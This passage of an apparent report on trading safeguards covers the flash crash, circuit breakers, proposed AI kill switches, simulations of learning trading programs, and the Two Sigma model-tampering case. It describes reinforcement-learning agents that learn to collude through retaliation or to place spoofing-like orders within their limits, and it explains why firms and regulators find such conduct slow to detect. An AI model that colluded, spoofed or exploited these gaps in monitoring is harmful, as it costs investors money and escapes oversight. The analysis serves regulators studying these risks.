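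The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, firms that buy from one trader and soon sell to another. Some traders also bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which carried the selling from the futures market into the stock market. But the intermediaries would hold only a limited number of contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

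Once the intermediaries had bought as much as they wanted, they traded largely with one another. According to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company's algorithm counted these trades as ordinary volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such an algorithm is set to sell about 9,000 in the next. If intermediaries double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it is set to sell 18,000, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them.

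By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The control is triggered when a chain of stop orders would push the E-mini's price by more than six index points, about half a percent at the time. Stop orders are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set a single reopening price, much as in the frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues later proposed.

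Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. While they were recovering, the fund company's algorithm sold its last 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, finishing at about 2:51. The fall therefore had more to do with the shortage of buyers than with the size of the sale.

### Safeguards that removed buyers

The five-second pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds that trade like shares) kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were placeholders that market makers had posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade on. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

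After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from their earlier levels. An investor whose stop order sold $10,000 of shares at 59 percent below the earlier price got only $4,100, because that sale fell short of the threshold and stood.

Many of the missing buyers had left because of their own safeguards. The staff report found that many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check the data and the firm's exposure. Such a pause is sensible for a single firm, and Knight would have benefited from one two years later. But when many firms pause together, buyers disappear while people who need to sell keep selling. Tighter limits at each firm could make this worse, because more firms would leave sooner.

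A minimum price on the fund company's algorithm would probably have helped, but it would not have helped against a different large seller or a chain of small sales like that of the ten funds.

US exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker, introduced after the crash of October 1987, but the flash crash did not trigger it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9 percent at its worst, and a halt required a fall of 10 percent, or 20 percent after 2:30 p.m.

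### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side, to compare second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in price. For high-frequency traders, this relationship was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, but it changed for slower market makers. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, because the same strategy can be harmless when there are many buyers and do damage when there are few.

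Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the official account of the large sale unconvincing. The data company Nanex argued that the fund company's algorithm only waited for buyers and never sent orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. That weakens Nanex's argument, though it does not prove that the sale alone caused the crash.

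In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The authorities said that on the day of the crash his program kept up large sell orders that at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini. He pleaded guilty in 2016. He is better described as a contributor to the crash than as its cause. His orders may have discouraged buyers, but he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash.

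The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash. The full report took almost five months, and the spoofing charge almost five years. The futures exchange's pause worked in five seconds because prices triggered it, so nobody had to know the cause first.

### Thresholds for the market and bands for single shares

US regulators and exchanges began by pausing trading in individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price rapidly moved 10 percent. In 2013, Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace these pauses with moving price bands, and new thresholds for halting the whole market took effect. China tried a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016.

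| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7 percent from previous close | 15-minute halt |
| US market, level 2 | Falls 13 percent | 15-minute halt |
| US market, level 3 | Falls 20 percent | Market closes for the day |
| US single shares | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Pause of at least 5 minutes |
| China, first threshold | CSI 300 index moves 5 percent | 15-minute halt |
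| China, second threshold | CSI 300 moves 7 percent | Market closes for the day |

The first two levels of the US market-wide circuit breaker apply only until 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. Trading in most large companies' shares is also limited to a band 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $50, it can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50, so it cannot sell for a penny even if that is the only bid left. If buyers return within 15 seconds, trading continues without a pause.

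### What happened when the breakers acted

The market-wide thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent and trading stopped, for a total of one hour across the four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and no one can know how the market would have behaved on those days without it. But trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the second threshold while that threshold applied.

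The halts did not reverse the falls. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, including 16 March, when it lost 12 percent. A circuit breaker can bring back buyers who left because they were confused or had reached a limit, as seems to have happened in 2010. In March 2020 investors were selling because the economy was shutting down, which a 15-minute halt could not change.

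The price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in ETFs. To price an ETF, a market maker adds up the prices of the shares it holds, and it usually buys or sells some of those shares to limit its risk. When many of the shares had not opened or were paused, market makers could do neither reliably, so they offered much lower prices or stopped quoting. The ETFs' prices then hit their own bands. One large ETF that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, though the index was never down much more than 5 percent. Pausing securities individually had left traders without the prices they needed to value the others. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause.

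China's circuit-breaker scheme lasted four trading days. On 4 January 2016, its first day, the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell 5 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the index's loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes, and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened so quickly that the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the scheme that night.

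Critics blamed the magnet effect. An investor who expects a halt, and may need cash before it ends, has a reason to sell now. If many investors do this, they bring the halt closer and give others the same reason to sell. The Chinese design made the incentive unusually strong. After the first halt, a fall of only two more percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the first and second thresholds is six points, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

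The speed of the fall after each Chinese halt fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Prices kept falling after the circuit breaker scheme ended, and the index lost about 6 percent on 26 January.

March 2020 is weak evidence in the other direction, because the first three halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to build. On 16 March the index closed one percentage point short of the 13 percent threshold, but by then it was too late in the day for that threshold to apply. Only the halt on 18 March, shortly before 1 p.m., came after hours in which investors could watch the threshold approach. The safest lesson from the two countries is that halts should be short, thresholds should be far apart, and closing for the day should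 be a remote possibility.

### Breeden's speech

Some regulators now ask whether AI agents will need their own circuit breaker. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the question on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that trading firms had so far mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Like Selig at the CFTC, she worried that agents might all trade the same way. That could make prices swing more in a crisis, especially if the agents' goals have drifted from the ones they were given.

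Breeden considered it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person in the loop for every action an agent takes, and the arithmetic of reviewing orders supports her. Human approval would also do little against this danger, because each reviewer would see only one reasonable sale, as in the example of the ten funds.

Regulators would therefore need to observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system, as well as check that each firm uses its models properly. Breeden listed three questions to study. The first is whether markets are resilient enough to cope with AI agents. The second is whether an agent's objective could include public goals, so that, for instance, it would gain less from selling into a collapsing market. The third is whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented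 the switch only as a question under study and did not say who would operate it. Computer Weekly featured it in the headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

In 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in November 2026 about traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

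Few firms give agents that much freedom yet. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 percent of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions. Another 22 percent reported conditional autonomy and only 2 percent broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey covers financial services generally, so it does not show how much trading those agents do, and a few very large traders could matter more than hundreds of small firms.

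### Simulated markets

Nobody has yet seen a real market in which language-model agents do most of the trading, so researchers simulate one. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market with an order book, dividends and several kinds of trader, with language models acting as the traders. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions. This consistency makes it easier for a firm to control its agent, but it also means that many firms giving similar instructions to the same model might get similar trades.

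The Bank of England is studying this with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos*, announced on 4 June 2026, puts agents built on language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers can control each manager's information and constraints to look for what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they also plan to test how agents behave under stress and whether interventions change what they do.

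Business Quarter reported that the project was still under way in late November 2026 and had published no results. Its design also limits what it can show, because portfolio managers decide what to own, whereas much of the damage in 2010 came from intermediaries that stopped buying within seconds. A simulation would need market makers that can stop trading, and several linked markets, to show whether halting one market helps or just moves the selling to another.

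### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Bank of England and the FCA were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". Its chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was ready for a major AI-related incident. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests to examine how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

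Breeden rejected the description in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was already surveying firms, questioning them through its supervisors and analysing scenarios. It was also working on simulations of agents that herd (trade in the same direction at the same time). She agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not commit to the separate AI test that the committee wanted. Instead, the Bank planned to use its AI scenarios to inform its broader stress tests and to add some of them to its tests of cyber and operational risks.

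Breeden had a reasonable case for patience. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A detailed rule for agents that hardly anyone used might have been wrong by the time they came into wider use. But nearly everything in the letter is a way of learning about the risk, and very little would limit the damage if something went wrong early. In October 2026 the Bank was still only considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

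The Bank of England's tone has since become more urgent. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Two weeks earlier, Hall had warned that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). He also warned of collusion between agents, which a halt would not address.

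### Telling faulty AI from ordinary selling

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September 2026, according to Popowicz (2026). The term could mean stopping all trading, stopping only the orders that AI systems send, or cutting firms off from a particular model. These measures would have very different effects.

The simplest AI kill switch would stop all trading, which circuit breakers already do when prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. Under present US rules, trading would stop for 15 minutes if AI agents drove the S&P 500 down by 7 percent before 3:25 p.m. A kill switch of this kind would change more in Britain, where exchanges pause trading in single shares but have no halt tied to a fall in the whole market.

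A kill switch that stopped only AI orders would need a definition of an AI order. The currency dealer in FMSB's example uses language models, but only several steps before the order, so it is unclear whether its orders would count. EU firms must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, so regulators could add a label for algorithms that use a language model. They would still have to decide how much influence the model must have before the label applies, and firms would have a reason to stay just below that level.

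Someone would also have to judge whether the AI was faulty. As an invented example, suppose faulty AI causes 5 of every 100 sudden falls, and a detector recognises 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. On average, it would flag 4.5 falls correctly and 9.5 wrongly, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Any detector of a rare event has this difficulty, and this one would have almost no past cases to learn from.

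The word "faulty" may also be too narrow. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee noted in November that harm could arise even if each AI system worked as intended. That was largely true in 2010, when the fund company's algorithm sold as instructed and many firms' safeguards paused trading as designed.

A selective switch could do harm even if AI orders were perfectly labelled, because AI systems buy as well as sell. Suppose a falling market has 1,000 sell orders and 800 buy orders, and AI systems sent 500 of the sell orders and 600 of the buy orders. Switching them off leaves 500 sell orders and only 200 buy orders, so the shortfall of buyers grows from 200 to 300. Cutting off access to a model could also widen the shortfall, and would leave firms holding positions that their usual system could no longer manage. The kill function that EU rules require inside each firm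 is a better tool for regulators who want to stop one firm's malfunctioning agent.

### Who would stop trading, and at what cost

A trading halt has to be triggered automatically to stop a fall as fast as the one in 2010, the steepest part of which lasted less than five minutes. Officials who conferred for ten minutes after it began would have stopped trading in the futures during the recovery. People can make slower decisions, such as whether to keep a market closed after an automatic halt. US law already allows the SEC to suspend trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but only after it notifies the president and the president replies without objecting.

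An automatic halt also has to cover linked markets. In 2010, traders spread the selling from futures to shares within minutes, and AI agents could do so faster. If London stopped trading British shares while related futures and funds still traded abroad, investors who needed to reduce risk would sell those futures and funds instead, and the Bank of England could not prevent this alone.

Halts are costly for anyone who needs to trade, such as a fund that must pay departing investors or a dealer that has just bought shares from a client and wants to offset the risk. While trading is stopped, the value of what they hold can still change. A rough estimate of the change comes from how much prices normally move in a day:

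*typical move during a halt = typical daily move × √(length of halt ÷ length of trading day)*

If prices typically move 5 percent over a turbulent 390-minute trading day, they would typically move about 1 percent during a 15-minute halt. A fund waiting to sell $100 million of shares could gain or lose about $1 million. During a five-second pause, the typical move would be about 0.07 percent, or $73,000. These estimates treat a halt like ordinary trading time, so they understate the risk if a halt frightens people. They also leave out the cost of missing a payment.

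The fund may still be better off waiting, since in a market without buyers it could end up selling its shares for a fraction of their value. But on this calculation, it is better to start with a pause of seconds, which is long enough for automated buyers to return, and to stop for longer only if they do not. A person would need the longer halt to intervene, and even 15 minutes would be far too short to find out whether an AI model was to blame.

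## Learning algorithms that cause harm within their limits

Limits on price, size and position compare an order, or a running total, with a number that someone chose in advance. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's router and Citigroup's basket. But it can't detect a series of ordinary-looking orders that misleads other traders, or two firms that both quote worse prices than they would if they competed. Programs that learn their own strategies can end up doing either without anyone planning it.

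In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, such as the profit on a trade. Over time it favours the actions that have earned the most reward. People define the reward and the actions the program may take, but they don't write its strategy.

### Two dealers' programs in the bond market

FMSB's review of AI in trading describes a hypothetical case in which two large dealers independently use reinforcement learning to quote prices for the bonds of medium-sized companies. Each dealer's program adjusts its prices and order sizes with little human input, and keeps learning from its own results. The review calls these programs agents, as specialists in reinforcement learning usually do, but they need not involve a language model.

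One danger is that both programs pull back at the same time. Suppose each dealer normally offers to buy up to €5 million of a bond at 99.80, where 100 is the amount the issuer will repay. After some bad news, both programs cut their offers to €1 million at 98.50, because buying during past price falls lost money. The new orders are smaller than usual and within every limit. But a pension fund that needs to sell €8 million of the bond now finds buyers for only €2 million. Each program's response is reasonable for its own firm, as were the safeguards that paused trading in 2010.

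A program may also treat its own effect on the price as news. For example, it buys €500,000 of a bond, and the price rises slightly. If it has learned that rising prices tend to keep rising, it buys more, and the price rises again. A position limit eventually stops the purchases, but only after they have distorted the price. When the program sells, it may push the price down in the same way.

FMSB's most serious example resembles spoofing. Suppose a program has €1 million of a bond to sell, and the best offer is 99.80. It enters an order to buy €5 million at 99.70. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their offers to 99.90. The program sells at that price and cancels its buy order. It earns €1,000 more than if it had sold straight away, and this reward makes it more likely to do the same again. The buy order was within the size limit and close to the market price, and because it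 never traded, it didn't add to the dealer's position.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), describes how a learning algorithm can cause harm without using inside information. The algorithm may recognise the steady pattern of a large institution's orders and trade ahead of them. If this lowered the average price by two cents for the pension fund selling 200,000 shares, the fund would lose €4,000. The AFM worries that large investors would respond by moving their trades away from public markets.

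These cases show what could happen, not how often it does.

### Two speculators that learned to hold back

Simulations provide firmer evidence that a program given an ordinary goal can learn a harmful strategy. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether learning programs would compete with one another in a simulated market.

A new asset trades in each period, much like an option about to expire, and then pays out its true value. Two speculators, both learning programs, know that value in advance. A "noise trader" buys or sells random amounts. A group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when its price is below the long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, sets the price and takes the other side of any orders left over.

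Suppose, in an invented example based on the model's formulas, that the asset is worth €1.00 on average but €1.12 today, and that every 100 units the speculators buy raise its price by one cent.

| Speculators' behaviour | Units each buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | €1.08 | €16 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 300 | €1.06 | €18 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 300 and 450 | €1.075 | €13.50 and €20.25 |

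Both programs earn more if both limit their purchases, but either can earn still more by buying extra while the other holds back. People in this position might agree to hold back. The programs could not communicate, and neither had information about the number of rivals or how the market set prices.

Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the asset's current value, plus the value and price in the previous period. With ten possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updated one of them:

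*new estimate = 99% × old estimate + 1% × (profit just earned + 95% × best estimate for the next situation)*

At first the programs mostly chose orders at random. They gradually did so less often and relied more on the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each set of market conditions and continued each one until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods. They then measured collusion on a scale where 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel:

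*collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)*

In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the average score was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10 percent more than they would have by competing. In the example above, a score of 0.75 would give each speculator €17.50, compared with €16 under competition.

Other investors paid for this. Each speculator averaged about 54 units of profit per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Prices also reflected less of what the speculators knew, so they were further from the assets' true values.

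### Retaliation and bad luck

Dou and colleagues found two ways for this to happen. When there was little random trading, each program could in effect detect from the last price whether its rival had held back. In the example, a price of €1.06 means both held back, while €1.075 means one bought more. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one, which made it unprofitable for a program to stop holding back.

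To test this explanation, the economists forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the economists removed the previous price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs were using prices to sustain the collusion.

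When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still earned more than they would have by competing. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise trader happens to buy heavily. The price jumps and the program takes a large loss, so it sharply lowers its estimate of the profit from orders of that size. It then avoids large orders, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. But after a lucky profit, it keeps placing the same order until further results correct the estimate. Large orders are the most exposed to luck, so both programs eventually abandon them. When the economists forced one program to trade aggressively under these conditions, the other didn't react.

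Dou and colleagues call these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The distinction matters for preventing harm because limiting a program's memory might stop it from retaliating, but the economists warn that this could also make it more likely to abandon large orders too soon. Collusion generally fell under both mechanisms when more speculators competed.

### How much the simulations say about real markets

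The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of US trading days, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Yang (2025) asked whether traders would train a program for so long and whether they would have enough data. Yang also pointed out that real market conditions change, while the simulated market kept the same rules.

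Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets, where millions of periods can pass in hours. This answers the objection about time but only partly answers the one about realism. Two competing firms would train their programs separately, each against its own imitation of the other's, so a strategy that holds prices up in one firm's simulator might fail against the rival's actual program.

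Newer methods need far less training. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of neural-network programs. Both programs in a pair had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten trades, and fast selling lowered the price for both. After 40,000 rounds, or 400,000 trades, both programs in every pair had lower trading costs than competition would have produced. At one trade per second, 400,000 trades would take about 17 trading days.

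The researchers then changed one program's first trade to one that would have been profitable if its opponent hadn't reacted. The opponent began selling faster, and in every pair this cost the first program more than it had gained from the change. The experiment weakens the objection about training time. But the programs again trained together, and the researchers had removed almost all random price movement. Retaliation is easiest to learn under these conditions.

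Learning programs do not always collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion* (2025), a market-making program trained to beat a rival captured much of the rival's business and narrowed spreads. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports signs of collusion in simulated power markets, particularly when the network limited how much electricity could flow between places. Such limits can shield local producers from competition. The evidence so far suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the program's reward and the market's design. None of these studies shows collusion between programs in a real securities market.

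### Explaining a model or monitoring what it does

A firm could try to prevent such conduct by finding out why its model chooses each order. FMSB expects this to become harder as models grow more complex, because it may be impossible to trace an output to particular inputs. It recommends that firms instead focus on monitoring outputs and keep independent controls outside the AI. For the bond dealers, these controls would include software that looks for prohibited patterns as well as limits on individual orders.

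FMSB represents market participants. Its members fund it, practitioners from member firms wrote the review, and a Bank of America executive chaired the working group. Those firms would bear the cost of new requirements, which is a reason for caution about FMSB's view that existing frameworks are a sound basis for governing AI and that there is no clear need for separate rules.

The technical argument is nevertheless sound for many models. If a model predicts that a share will trade at €50.10 in five minutes, the firm can wait five minutes and measure the error without knowing how the model works.

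Monitoring is less effective against collusion. A dealer can see that its program charges a spread of 20 cents, but not what the spread would have been if both dealers' programs had competed. Higher profits might mean that the program is colluding or that it predicts prices well. Dou and colleagues' two mechanisms produced similar profits for different reasons, so a firm could not tell from profits alone what to fix.

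AFM puts more weight on evidence from firms, which should be able to show that their safeguards against manipulation still work after a model goes live and after each retraining, since further learning can weaken them. Firms should also be able to reconstruct past trading decisions. AFM warns that harmful behaviour is harder to detect or stop if nobody can explain the model. But it also says that regulators should monitor how models behave in live trading instead of relying on the constraints developers build into them.

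The two positions are closer than they seem. A firm can reconstruct a decision by saving the model version and its input data, then running the model again. This would show whether the same inputs lead to the same order, which FMSB also considers a minimum requirement. The firm could then change one input at a time. For example, if the program stops placing large buy orders whenever it has nothing to sell, that is evidence of spoofing, even if nobody can interpret the model's internal calculations. Koulouris and Campajola's experiment worked in much the same way.

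Controlled tests of this kind are probably more useful against harmful conduct than a written explanation of the model or passive monitoring. But a test covers only the situations that someone thinks to try, and a program that continues to learn may behave differently a month later.

### Why detection is slower than a limit check

Software can check an order against a size limit before the order leaves the firm, because the check needs only the order and the limit. Detecting harmful conduct requires comparisons over time, often with data that no single firm has.

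| Conduct | What to compare | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized order | The order and its limit | The firm |
| Chasing its own price impact | The program's trades and later prices | The firm |
| Spoofing | Orders, cancellations and trades on both sides of the market | The firm and each trading venue |
| Withdrawing together | Several dealers' quotes over the same minutes | Trading venues or regulators |
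| Collusion | Actual and competitive profits, and responses to rivals | No single firm |

A simple rule isn't enough to stop spoofing. Market makers routinely cancel orders on both sides, so a rule against cancelling a buy order soon after selling would stop much of their normal business. Surveillance software has to look for repetition, such as a firm's large orders nearly always appearing just before it trades in the other direction. The software can find that pattern only after the trading program has used it several times. AFM adds that algorithms may vary their timing, spread their orders across venues or adapt to the monitoring.

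Someone then has to review the results. Suppose a firm's programs produce a million sequences of orders a day and its surveillance software flags one in 10,000. If each of the 100 alerts takes 20 minutes to investigate, the firm needs more than four full-time analysts. Neither FMSB nor AFM estimates what such surveillance costs. Surveillance does not have to slow trading, because the software can work on copies of the orders. But it requires staff and data from the firm, and other traders bear the harm until someone recognises the pattern.

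Collusion takes longer still to establish because the extra profit is small compared with normal variation. A rough estimate of the time needed is:

*days of data ≈ (2 × typical daily variation in profit ÷ extra daily profit)²*

If a firm's daily profit typically varies by as much as its average, a 10 percent increase would take about 400 trading days, or around 19 months, to stand out from the daily variation. This assumes that the investigator knows what the profit would have been under competition and that market conditions stay the same, so a real investigation would probably take longer. A firm can also earn 10 percent more for innocent reasons.

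### Whether collusion between programs is different

FMSB argues that collusion between AI agents is "in principle not different" from collusion between two human traders or two firms with highly automated strategies, though it acknowledges that collusion may seem more likely with AI agents. In economic terms, FMSB's argument is largely right. Dou and colleagues' retaliation mechanism closely follows a theory that economists developed in the 1980s to explain how firms could keep prices high. Investors lose the same amount whether people or programs hold back. Yang also concludes that policies based on economic theory remain largely valid, because the programs behaved much as the theory predicts.

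Dou and colleagues' simulations are evidence against FMSB's suggestion that coordination between AI systems would probably depend on someone designing goals that encouraged it. Each program's only goal was its own trading profit. That is an ordinary goal for a firm to choose, so a reviewer checking it for signs of collusion would have found nothing wrong.

To prove collusion, competition authorities look for communication or evidence of shared intent, such as messages between traders. Two programs that learn to avoid competing leave no such messages. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) argues that the word "collusion" does not apply, because it means a secret agreement and the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. Brown's definition is closer to how the law works, but it makes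 the problem for regulators more serious, since investors could pay the same cost without anyone breaking the rules against collusion.

Programs may also make more similar mistakes than people do. FMSB's list of potential risks includes flaws and biases that spread among AI systems built with similar techniques or training data. Human traders at different banks are less likely to have learned from the same experience.

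Programs should be easier to investigate than human traders in one way, because an investigator can rerun the same situation with one decision changed. Koulouris and Campajola stopped both programs from learning and ran them repeatedly, which is almost like having two traders relive the same morning 500 times with one decision changed. A regulator could use the same test on two dealers' programs to see whether one retaliates when the other offers investors a better price.

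But the test would require working copies of both programs, so the dealers couldn't run it themselves unless one gave the other access to its model. Firms would probably resist giving copies to a regulator, as they did when the CFTC proposed inspecting their source code. If the programs kept learning during live trading, the dealers would also have to save copies regularly, or the versions that caused the harm might no longer exist by the time anyone investigated.

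## Inside the firm: who may change a model and who answers for it

Someone inside the firm can also alter a model after it has been tested. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm with more than $60 billion under management, a researcher altered more than a dozen approved models without permission. The changes began in November 2021, and the firm took until August 2023 to address the weakness that allowed them.

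Two Sigma's models decide what to buy and sell for its clients. Researchers design the models, the firm approves them for live trading, and software turns the models' forecasts into orders. In a firm like this, someone who can change an approved model has more influence over the trades than someone monitoring the orders.

### What the researcher changed

A firm that combines many models wants each new one to predict something the others miss. If a new model repeats an older model's forecasts, the firm bets twice on the same idea. The SEC found in its order of January 2025 that the researcher had changed settings that limited this overlap. A simplified version of such a setting might work like this:

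*model's contribution = its forecast − d × the part that older models already predict*

Suppose the older models predict that a share will rise 1 percent and the new one predicts 1.2 percent. If d is 1, the new model contributes only the extra 0.2 percentage points, and the combined forecast is 1.2 percent. If someone changes d to 0, the new model contributes its whole forecast, and the combined forecast becomes 2.2 percent. The software then buys far more of the share than the approved version would. The new model also looks more useful than it is, because its contribution includes the 1 percent that the older models already predicted.

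That credit can be worth a lot to the model's designer. In September 2025 the SEC sued the researcher, Jian Wu, alleging that he manipulated the models to collect millions of dollars in pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Two Sigma settled its own case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Pre-trade controls would have helped little, because no one could tell from a single order that the approved model would have chosen a different one.

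### Which clients lost and which gained

Some portfolios did worse than they would have with the approved models, and others did better. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that the changes had cost outside clients about $170 million, and that other funds, mostly for Two Sigma's executives and employees, had gained about $450 million.

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation. It also agreed to pay a $90 million penalty, split equally between its two advisory companies. Gains in other funds did not cancel the losses, because clients whose funds did badly received none of those gains. The funds that gained had also taken risks that nobody had approved, and they could have lost money.

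Losses of $165 million over 21 months average about $375,000 per trading day, an amount Knight lost about every two seconds. The total was about a quarter of a percent of the money Two Sigma managed, and a loss of that size is easy to mistake for the result of an unremarkable year. To see the harm clearly, the firm had to work out what the approved models would have done.

### A weakness that employees had known about since 2019

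Two Sigma protected its models' code better than their settings. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes code stored in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update. As the models needed more settings, researchers began storing the larger sets in a database called celFS. Researchers and other employees could read and write to this database, so they could change some live models without approval.

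A setting can matter as much as the code that reads it. In the example above, changing d from 1 to 0 nearly doubles the forecast without altering a line of code, so reviewers who check only the code will miss the change.

Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, 32 months before the unauthorised changes began. Restricting access during that time could have prevented the changes. The SEC faulted the firm for failing to adopt written procedures to address the weakness and for failing to supervise the researcher.

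It is less clear why the database stayed open for so long. The most likely explanation is that open access was convenient for researchers and had not yet caused a visible loss. Disagreement among the firm's leaders may have contributed, although a firm should not need its founders to agree before it restricts access to a database. In a March 2023 filing, Two Sigma disclosed that its management committee had been unable to agree on several matters, including the roles of senior officers.

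The SEC also penalised Two Sigma for requiring departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, a requirement that could have discouraged warnings. Employees who know about a weakness are also a form of oversight, especially when managers know about it and have not fixed it.

### What change control requires, and what it costs

Change control is a set of rules for altering a system already in use. For a trading model, the rules need to cover its code, its settings and the data it learns from. A researcher proposes a change and explains it. A second person, whose pay does not depend on the result, reviews it. Software then installs the approved version, which the researcher cannot alter directly.

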